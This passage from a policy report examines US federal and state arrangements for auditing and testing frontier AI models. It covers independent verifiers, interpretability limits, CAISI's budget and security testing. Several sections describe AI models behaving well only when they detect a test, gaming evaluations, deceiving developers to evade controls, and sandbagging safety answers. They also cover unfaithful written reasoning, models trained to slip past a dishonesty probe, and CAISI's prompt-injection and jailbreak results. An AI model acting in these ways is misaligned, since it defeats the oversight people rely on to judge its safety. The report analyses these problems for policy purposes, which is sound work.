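The alternatives to the benefit test also have problems. A fixed limit on risk could block a model that would save far more lives than it endangered, and a ban on all catastrophic risk would probably rule out every frontier model. The benefit test at least requires someone outside the company to weigh the benefits against the risks. But that person would need to forecast economic and medical benefits as well as test for weapons knowledge, and the list of required contents for an applicant's plan does not include a method for estimating benefits.

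### The White House accord

The heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

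An audit of only those internal controls would be close to a compliance audit. A signatory could, however, accidentally make its promise to hire an outside auditor legally enforceable by including it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. If it then failed to hire one, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty for not following the framework.

### What happens when a framework omits a risk

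Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer with the lax biological threshold, shows how much the choice of arrangement matters. Suppose Larkfield corrects its threshold and follows its framework exactly. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not chemical weapons, and Larkfield's new model is very good at helping amateurs make a nerve agent.

Larkfield's own tests would not reveal the danger, because none of them covered chemical weapons. Its release report would accurately describe the biological and cyber tests. A careful reader might notice that chemical weapons were missing and ask about them, but would not know that the model was dangerous.

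Whether an outside evaluator found the problem would depend on what its contract let it test. A laboratory hired to repeat the biological tests would probably miss it too, but a team of chemists free to try whatever they liked might find it within days. It is unclear whether Larkfield would have to publish the chemists' result, because the reports cover assessments made under the framework and this one was not. The ban on misleading statements would still apply.

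The compliance auditor in Illinois would compare Larkfield's conduct with its framework and find no deviation. A good auditor might mention the omission in passing, but the formal report would still be clean, which could do harm if investors or customers took it to mean the model was safe.

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would use the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes chemical weapons, and its own approved methods. It should therefore find the omission, test for the capability, record a deficiency and recommend filters. If the model was already available to the public, the IVO might well decide that the risk was imminent and refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. It would fail only if its own plan had the same omission and the Under Secretary had approved the plan without noticing.

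In California, Larkfield could get the same quality of assessment by hiring an IVO under SB 813. A company that had not thought about chemical weapons might benefit greatly from one. But hiring an IVO would be voluntary, so a company could decline if it suspected a problem and preferred not to know.

### Could outside scrutiny fail?

Developers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit fees for a compliance audit that depend on its result, and SB 813 applies the same rule to independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 bars auditors from auditing their own work and from assigning anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a material role at the developer in the subject of the audit. It also bars individuals from negotiating for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would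 have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final text lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

These rules prevent crude conflicts of interest, but auditors still depend on developers for repeat business. The FRONTIER Act addresses this best, because a lenient IVO would risk its licence and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check its findings. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, would also report every year on how independent the IVOs were. A stronger remedy would be for the government to assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, but none of these texts provides for that.

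The bill would also make an IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, few organisations would take on the work, because one honest mistake could lead to claims for billions of dollars. But with the immunity, an IVO's main incentive to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence.

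The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. Legislators should therefore not treat Fathom as a neutral judge of whether IVOs work, though its involvement does not make the idea wrong.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a different objection. In a letter of concern recorded in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), it argued that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly. By August the group opposed the bill outright in its *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). California's legislators conceded part of the point about immaturity by requiring registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

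Immature methods are a much bigger problem for IVOs than for compliance auditors. An ordinary auditor can check from records whether Larkfield ran the tests it promised, but an IVO has to judge whether a model gives an amateur dangerous help, a scientific question on which two competent laboratories might disagree. Verification by IVOs is the arrangement that could catch an omitted risk, but it also rests on the weakest science. That is not in itself a reason for legislators to wait, because a developer's own claim that its model is safe rests on the same science and nobody independent has checked it.

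There may also be too few qualified auditors. MultiState says the delay until 2028 gives the AI safety community roughly a year and a half to build the expertise that Illinois will require. The first Illinois audits will be due before California has to open its registry of auditors. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage. Its duty to hire an IVO would start a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on work, and would never start if nobody qualified.

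The country may not need many auditors, since only a handful of companies are likely to need audits. But in such a small market, each auditor depends more on each client, which makes it harder to stay independent. Strict rules on independence also shrink the pool of auditors, because many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. AB 1405 addresses this with a 12-month gap that applies to each developer separately. The FRONTIER Act requires independence from the whole AI industry, and a regulator who read that strictly could exclude most of the experts.

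The hardest objection is that a model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. An outside evaluator would then be no less prone to error than the developer. A compliance auditor would correctly certify that the developer had run the test, but the result would be worthless, and more audits of the same kind would not help.

An IVO would have a better chance, because it would have continuing access to the developer's systems and records. It could compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its real use inside the company, and withdraw an earlier finding if the two differed. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report any model that deceived it to get around its controls, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the developer or the IVO must first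 notice the deception, and logs of a model's outputs may not reveal it.

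## Do state bills match the federal goals on interpretability and robustness?

Examining a model's internal workings as well as its outputs could help if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The federal government has set up a research programme to learn how to do this reliably. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois neither fund interpretability research nor require developers to use it. The states come a little closer to the federal goal on robustness, because large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate, and adequate safeguards would have to withstand attack.

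### What the White House asked for

According to the AGORA copy of the AI Action Plan, the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output. The White House recommended three actions in response. DARPA would lead a technology programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (techniques for making a system reliably do what its operators intend). The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending, would prioritise the same subjects. Several departments would also organise a hackathon where academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, described such events as basically open invitations to outside experts.

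The American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025) called these actions modest given the risks and, like the Federation of American Scientists, raised concerns about money and timelines.

A White House memo of September 2025 told agencies to focus AI research on areas including "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" and adversarial robustness, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that a later White House strategy names interpretability and robustness as critical technologies. But the AI part of that list has 12 entries, including robotics and swarms of autonomous machines, so it is hard to tell from the list how much money either subject will get. The new strategic plan does not appear to have come out.

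### AI Forge, the federal research programme

DARPA opened its AI Forge programme to universities on 1 June 2026, a little over ten months after the White House released the AI Action Plan. The research agenda came partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for research teams, justifies public funding by arguing that the problems on the agenda have no immediate commercial payoff. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, made a similar case the month before the AI Action Plan was released.

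The guide uses "interpretability" more broadly than most researchers do. One of its five interpretability challenges is to find the cause of a failure without access to the model's internals. For example, an AI agent that manages fuel deliveries for an air force might save a mistaken note about which runway is closed on its 12th step, then send a tanker to the wrong base on its 300th. An explanation of the 300th step alone would not reveal the earlier mistake. DARPA wants tools that trace the failure back to the note and keep a record that investigators can check.

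Other challenges do concern internals. DARPA wants to know which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. It also wants software that produces explanations automatically, because experts cannot analyse every large model by hand. The work on control includes secure enclosures for AI agents, ways to correct an agent while it is running, and models that stop and ask for guidance when they are unsure. On robustness, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, says the challenges for the second round of funding are to keep a system working while attackers adapt to its defences and to restore it after they have compromised it.

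A university may submit one short proposal per round, on one challenge. A governing council invites some teams to present their ideas, then chooses the winners, who get 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the result. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to its *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Six awards at the cap would cost $9 million plus computing. For comparison, NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's total AI spending at over $700 million a year.

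By the end of August 2026, the forum had 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Even a project that started in September 2026 would not finish until autumn 2027. The second round adds a fourth subject, "AI assurance", which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. CAISI has a new name following President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes much the same work, including voluntary agreements with developers.

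The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan's 103 recommendations, found that a majority had made progress by August 2026, even counting only publicly verifiable progress. This is a fair measure of administrative effort, but the recommendation here was to "launch" a programme, which DARPA could do in full before anyone understood models any better.

DARPA has also started a separate programme, CLARA, which aims to make AI trustworthy by combining machine learning with automated reasoning, software that derives conclusions through explicit logical steps (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). A person can check each step. If the approach worked at scale, engineers would have less need to decipher finished models because they would have built parts of them to be checkable. It would do little for the frontier models that companies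 already sell.

### Is there a state counterpart?

The three frontier laws contain nothing like AI Forge, and they do not require a developer's framework to cover interpretability. The closest thing is CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 directs a state consortium to plan. Researchers could use it to study the internals of models, but the law does not reserve money or computing time for that purpose.

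States have passed well over a hundred other AI laws, and a small grant for interpretability could easily be in one of them or in a university budget. States also support the research outside AI legislation, by running public universities. The participants in AI Forge include the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University at Buffalo, one from each state with a frontier law. If one of them wins an award, federal money will pay for a project in a department that the state has helped to fund.

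On robustness, Texas gives some companies a legal defence if they discover a violation through adversarial testing. This rewards companies for testing their own systems, whereas AI Forge would pay universities to develop better ways to attack and protect AI systems.

### Three kinds of transparency

Many state laws require companies to explain their AI, which is easily mistaken for interpretability. One example is Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, which the legislature replaced in 2026. The act covered decisions with serious consequences for a person, such as whether to offer her a job or a loan. If an AI system was a substantial factor in a decision that went against her, the company had to give her the main reasons, explain how the system contributed, and identify the kinds and sources of data the system used.

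Suppose a bank refuses Ana a loan because a model scores her application at 48 and the pass mark is 60. When the bank reruns the model with her debts lowered from $30,000 to $15,000, the score rises to 65. The bank can now tell Ana, without having looked inside the model, that her debts were a main reason for the refusal. With that explanation, she can correct the figure if it is wrong or apply again when she owes less.

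The bank could also publish how it tested the model. It might disclose that it ran 10,000 old applications through the model and checked the scores against which loans people later repaid. This would help a regulator judge the model's overall accuracy, but it would not explain why the bank refused Ana's application.

An interpretability researcher would examine what happens inside the model as it processes Ana's application. She might find an internal pattern that tracks the applicant's neighbourhood, suppress it, and see Ana's score rise to 62. The debts mattered, as the bank said, but so did the neighbourhood, which neither Ana's letter nor the accuracy test showed.

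Frontier laws require developers to disclose their tests. Colorado's law instead required explanations of individual decisions, with the aim of treating people fairly. That duty would not help with a model that teaches an amateur to make a nerve agent, because the model has made no decision about anyone who could ask for the reasons. Developers can often provide both kinds of transparency without interpretability, which state legislators have left to researchers.

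### How interpretability can enter state law indirectly

A developer can make interpretability compulsory for itself by committing to it in its framework. If Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, writes that it will search each model's internal activity for signs of deception before release, SB 53 requires it to do so, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would check its records. The duty lasts only as long as Larkfield keeps that commitment in its framework, and a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out in case the method proved unworkable on the next model.

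The other route is through incident reports. The state laws already require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them, and the FRONTIER Act would create the same duty. The developer must first detect the deception. Ordinary records are sometimes enough, for example when a model claims to have deleted a file but the server log shows that it copied the file elsewhere. A model that deliberately gives a weak answer to a safety question leaves no such trace, so Larkfield might need evidence from inside the model to distinguish deceit from incompetence.

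The laws do not require Larkfield to be able to get that evidence. If it invests in detection and finds two cases, it must report both, while a competitor that never looks has nothing to report. The state's annual figures could then make the more careful company's models seem more dangerous, at least to an official who knew which company filed the reports.

### Why a duty to interpret would be hard to write

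A legislator could try to close this gap by regulating it directly. If the bill required developers to "examine the internal workings" of each model, a company could comply by having one engineer spend an afternoon on it. But no company could fully comply with a requirement to explain why the model produces dangerous outputs, because nobody can yet do that for a whole frontier model. Current methods are even further from proving that a model is not deceptive, if a bill required that.

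Interpretability methods can often show only a correlation. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. They record the activity while the model produces true and false statements, and the probe learns to distinguish the two. It might then flag a lie in a new conversation. But if it learned to recognise something that merely accompanied lying in the examples, such as a nervous tone, it could miss a calm lie. To show that a pattern causes an output, researchers have to suppress or strengthen the pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted. DARPA considers this causal work promising, but describes it as academic research that is not yet ready for operators in the field.

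Interpretability analysis is also slow and incomplete. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that their method for tracing a model's internal steps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They examined an older model, and methods have improved since, but DARPA still said in June 2026 that interpretability methods "do not currently scale". AI agents are harder to interpret because an investigator must explain a long series of actions rather than a single answer.

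Legislators may not be able to avoid the problem by relying on a model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce while they work towards an answer. Anyone can read this text, and it often looks like a complete explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In the same Anthropic work, a model added 36 and 59 using one internal pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

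The reasoning a model writes before answering can also be incomplete. In another 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39 percent. These models are old, and the rates for a current model could be much better or worse. Still, the experiment shows that an auditor could read all of a model's written reasoning and not find what determined the answer.

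Developers may even lose some of this partial view. Researchers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have warned, according to the American Enterprise Institute, that training models only for results can push their reasoning into shortcuts that people cannot follow. DARPA's guide warns that automatic explanations can be "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that would lead people to trust a system too much. A statute that rewarded companies for producing explanations could lead them to produce many unfaithful ones.

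Even a good detector would be unreliable as legal evidence, because serious deception is presumably rare. Suppose Larkfield's detector catches 95 percent of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, and that one output in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million outputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged outputs would be deceptive.

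Treating every alarm as an incident would overwhelm officials with false reports, while a law that waited for confirmed cases would let Larkfield decide how hard to investigate. Engineers could reduce the false alarms by requiring a stronger signal or a second kind of evidence, but they would then miss more real cases. A legislature has no good basis for choosing that balance now, and the right choice would probably change with each new model.

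### Mandate the evidence, or only fund the research?

The best argument for a mandate is that testing a model's outputs may not be enough. DARPA's guide acknowledges that capable agents can "game" an evaluation once they detect that they are in one. A third Anthropic experiment from 2025 suggests that access to more than outputs can help. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This is evidence against relying only on outside tests, but a planted objective in one model is weak evidence about natural deception in others, and the training data may have helped more than the internals did.

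A mandate for evidence from inside the model would also give companies a reason to pay for better interpretability methods. At present they can deploy models they barely understand, and they gain little legally by understanding them better. Companies also have far more money and better access to frontier models than any university team on a $1.5 million budget.

However, a mandate written today would require methods that may be obsolete in two years, and it might make those methods less reliable. A company whose model had to pass a probe for dishonesty before release would be tempted to keep training the model until the probe stopped flagging it. The model would then receive the same certificate whether it had become more honest or had learned to be dishonest in a way the probe did not detect.

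Funding avoids this, and AI Forge has a particular advantage because the government wants teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences. Any developer or state auditor could then use it, though none would have to. DARPA has also aimed the programme at the needs of soldiers and intelligence officers. Much of that work should carry over to public safety, since a way to trace an agent's mistakes is useful to anyone who uses the agent. But an agency that wants to know whether a targeting system will work in combat has different priorities from a state that is worried about what amateurs could do with a chatbot.

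The Federation of American Scientists proposed that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes uses, and make research agreements with AI companies to test critical systems and study how they work. A purchasing rule would affect only companies that want federal contracts, but many frontier developers do. An agency can also revise its requirements for each new contract far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

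It seems too early for states to require developers to do interpretability work, but they could reasonably require developers to disclose any they have done. Large developers must already describe the role of outside evaluators in their risk assessments. A state could also ask whether those evaluators had access to the model's internals, whether any of the developer's safety claims relied on evidence from those internals, and how often the method used to obtain that evidence had been wrong in trials. A developer that had done no such work could comply by writing "none". New York could probably introduce these questions first, using its new office's rulemaking power.

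## Who builds the standards, testbeds and computing for evaluation?

Disclosure rules are useful only if developers have sound methods to disclose. A sound evaluation needs agreed measures, instructions for running the test, secure computing, skilled staff and access to the model. The federal government does most of the public work on measures and instructions, and it runs the main public office that tests frontier models. California and New York have focused on computing for researchers. At both the federal and state levels, developers largely decide whether outsiders may examine their models.

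### Agreed measures and instructions

Suppose Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer, reports that its new model correctly answered 70 percent of a set of virology questions, and a competitor reports 76 percent. The comparison means little unless both companies used the same questions and gave their models the same number of attempts and the same web access. The state frontier laws require summaries of results but do not prescribe a common test.

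The White House's AI Action Plan assigned the work on common methods to federal agencies. NIST and CAISI were to publish guidance to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes. CAISI was also to gather agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare what they had learned, and to develop new measurement methods with NIST's AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations formed in 2024.

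CAISI's most direct guidance for testers is a draft of January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The draft covers three stages of a test:

1. The tester decides what the result is for and chooses a benchmark that measures it. A virology quiz may be a poor guide to whether a model can help someone who is working at a laboratory bench.
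2. The tester fixes and records the settings, such as the tools the model may use, then runs the test and checks for faults.
3. The tester analyses the results, states how uncertain they are, and claims no more than the test supports.

A companion paper of February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), deals with the uncertainty and distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. If Larkfield's quiz were a random sample of 100 virology questions, the standard error of its 70 percent score would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95 percent range would run from roughly 61 to 79 percent, so the competitor's 76 percent might reflect luck in which questions were chosen. With 1,000 questions, the range would shrink to about 67 to 73 percent.

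Both documents are voluntary, and they are most useful for tests with answers that software can score. AI agents are harder to evaluate. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, pointed out that a tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake along the way. For instance, the agent might have sent the traveller's passport details to the wrong company. Someone has to examine every step, which takes far longer than scoring answers.

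### Secure testbeds

A testbed is a controlled site for trying out a system. If testers ask an agent to attack a copy of a power company's network, they need machines that the agent cannot use to reach the real network. Tests on weapons may also require a site where staff can handle classified information.

The White House wanted the Energy Department and NSF to invest in the Action Plan's testbeds mainly so that researchers could pilot AI in farming, transport, health care and other industries, and bring new systems to market. A hospital trial might show that a scheduling tool works well without showing whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

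The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 is closer to what a frontier evaluator needs. It would have the Energy Department and NIST set up a testbed programme with NSF, open to national laboratories and private companies. Assessments would prioritise weaknesses connected with dangers such as autonomous cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Users would have to reimburse the national laboratories for their resources unless the Commerce Secretary waived the charge, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Without a waiver, a university team or a small evaluator could be unable to afford the testbed.

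### Public computing

The federal government provides computing to researchers through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme at NSF that began in 2024. The CREATE AI Act would make it permanent. Rep. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, worried that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

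New York's Empire AI is a consortium of universities that provides a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo for research in the public interest. Governor Hochul announced it in January 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money, including up to $275 million from the state. Researchers at member universities could use the centre to study the safety of open-weight models, but they would compete for computing time with colleagues working on climate or medicine.

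California's CalCompute is at a much earlier stage, and researchers cannot yet run tests on it. Senator Wiener carried the idea from the vetoed SB 1047 into SB 53. The law describes a public cloud for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and one of its aims is to widen access to computing. But SB 53 requires a consortium to produce only a plan, due by 1 January 2027, and even that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

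Federal and state governments both subsidise computing for researchers. The states may be providing more money. Empire AI's announced total was more than 40 times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, although that total is a construction budget that spans several years and covers every kind of AI research. Even with a thousand chips, though, a university cannot test a closed model in depth unless its developer agrees.

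### CAISI's money and staff

The federal government has a dedicated evaluation office, CAISI, but has given it little money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. IFP, a think tank, puts the total at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to a letter from members of the House, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

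IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing. IFP budgets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, because so much of the work needs people. Testers have to try different software set-ups to find the limit of what a model can do. They must also read hundreds of pages of its output to check whether it guessed an answer or failed only because the question was faulty.

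| Amount for CAISI | Per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Fiscal 2026, with the loan | About $15 million | IFP's calculation |
| H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Bill |
| IFP's minimum for basic evaluations | $26 million | Estimate |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $28 million | Request to Congress |
| IFP's cost for all the Action Plan's tasks | $84 million | Estimate |
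| Great American AI Act, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $100 million | Draft bill |

The fiscal 2027 request would therefore pay for little more than IFP's minimum. An office of that size could run its core tests on new American and foreign models but could not, for example, help DARPA with interpretability research. IFP argues for a bigger CAISI and chose the assumptions behind its $84 million figure, which is better read as an informed proposal than a neutral estimate. But CAISI's current budget is small, at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP.

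The request would also expand CAISI while shrinking NIST overall. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows CAISI's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million while funding for NIST's laboratory programmes falls from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The laboratories would lose almost seven times what CAISI would gain. NIST planned to protect its AI work from the cuts, but CAISI also depends on measurement expertise elsewhere in the institute.

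Leadership turnover has made CAISI less stable. According to AP, its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report published by CNA and based on one by The Information. Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings.

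CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The halt in publishing may do more immediate harm than the small budget, because state officials and private auditors can learn from a federal test only if CAISI releases the method or the result.

### The bills to give CAISI a statute

The office has existed since 2023 without formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A Commerce Secretary can change its purpose without a vote, as Howard Lutnick did when he renamed it in June 2025. A statute would give the office duties that only Congress could remove, but it would not guarantee funding. An authorisation of $100 million a year only permits that spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money in a separate act.

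The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised that amount for three years. It would also have let CAISI charge fees to large frontier developers and the IVOs it licensed, and pay critical technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten AI and data centre bills, including H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by 29 votes to 0. The bill would put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. CAISI would measure the risks of frontier systems, share information with groups outside government and work with foreign safety institutes, according to Rep. Foushee's office (2026). Committee members added research on interpretability, standards for AI agents, and assessments of how far AI can carry out AI research by itself.

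Three of the other bills relate to evaluation. The READ AI Models Act would have NIST develop templates for documenting models. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would set up a voluntary programme and a national database for flaws in AI systems. The Workforce for AI Trust Act would fund training for people who build and evaluate AI, and an amendment added support for independent testing. None of the three would require developers to submit models for testing.

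H.R. 9363 sets CAISI's funding at $20 million a year, less than the administration itself requested for fiscal 2027. Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say exactly what CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts it could hire. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said the budget should perhaps be higher still, but he did not want to endanger the bill. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Given this agreement, the low figure seems to reflect legislative caution more than opposition to CAISI.

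By 17 September, none of the bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then left Washington until after the midterm elections. On 24 November, Republicans still hoped to pass an AI bill with money for CAISI before the new Congress convenes on 3 January (Vedomosti, 2026, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and members must reintroduce them.

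CAISI therefore entered December without a statute or a settled budget. Federal funding runs out after 11 December, and negotiators were discussing a stopgap that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). A stopgap normally continues the previous year's funding, so it would delay the increase to $28 million.

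### New York's supervisory office

The closest state counterpart to CAISI is the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will administer the RAISE Act. Its supervisory work requires lawyers and people who can judge whether a risk assessment makes sense, but not a laboratory. Neither the RAISE Act nor its counterparts in California and Illinois directs state staff to test models themselves.

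New York has a promising way to pay for expertise, because large developers cover the cost of administering the law. If six developers split a $6 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The budget could support more than a dozen technical specialists at IFP's rate, with money left for lawyers. The office would still have to compete for specialists with AI companies, which pay far more than governments usually can.

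### Do the states depend on federal science?

The states have created duties to assess and report risks without creating a public body to develop the tests. They arguably rely on the federal government for that technical work, but it is not the only source. Developers wrote frameworks and tested their models before any state required it, and SB 53 took effect while CAISI's guidance on benchmarks was still unpublished. IFP assigns few staff to general capability tests even in its larger budget because industry "already excels" at them. It also expects much of the research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack to happen outside government.

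Private work is a weaker substitute for government work when the danger involves classified information. A company can measure whether its model helps biology students follow a published protocol, but it may have no lawful way to compare the model's answers with classified knowledge of how a weapon works. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for weapons risks with the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which have relevant experts that no state university could easily replace.

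Private evaluators also depend on the companies whose models they test. AP notes that developers can restrict evaluators' access or stop using them. Each developer can also choose the measures that suit it. Federal guidance could make the results easier to compare, but Larkfield can ignore it unless a state rule, a contract or its own framework makes it compulsory.

States could fill part of the gap without building another CAISI. New York could reserve some of Empire AI's computing time for independent evaluations of open-weight models, on condition that researchers publish their methods. California could include a similar reservation in the plan for CalCompute. These evaluations would give state officials evidence that neither a developer nor the White House could withhold, though they would not help with classified weapons tests or closed models.

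## Who tests frontier models for national security risks?

Federal officials and state legislators worry about mostly the same threats. The White House counts cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among national security risks, and California, New York and Illinois include all of these in their definitions of catastrophic risk. But the federal government tests models for these dangers itself, if the developer agrees, while the states require large developers to assess their own models and publish a summary.

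The overlap is weaker for cyberattacks. The state laws leave out attacks that a person supervises, while federal testers want to know whether a model can break into a bank's network no matter who is directing it. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the federal concern because its definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a "cyber weapon", according to Rep. Trahan's office.

### CAISI's agreements and results

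CAISI has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that these new agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

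Access without safeguards matters because testers can learn little about a model's capabilities from a refusal. If the public version of a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns only that the safeguards worked on that request. A security agency also needs to know what the model could help someone do if they stole its weights and removed its safeguards.

In December 2024, CAISI, then under an earlier name, published results from a test of OpenAI's o1 that it ran jointly with its British counterpart. The model solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45 percent), while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14 (35 percent). With so few challenges, chance could easily explain some of the gap. Because the challenges were public, the result is also weak evidence of how o1 would have done against a well-defended network.

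In a larger study in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one part, it planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read during ordinary tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

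These numbers measure how easily someone can misuse a model, not how much damage the model could do. A weak model that complies with every malicious request may be less dangerous than a very capable one that complies with one in fifty. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI needed no agreement to test its models. CAISI depends on the developer's consent to test closed American models, and the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

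### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Much of the order concerns the defence of government networks. The part on testing, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

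1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The NSA director decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
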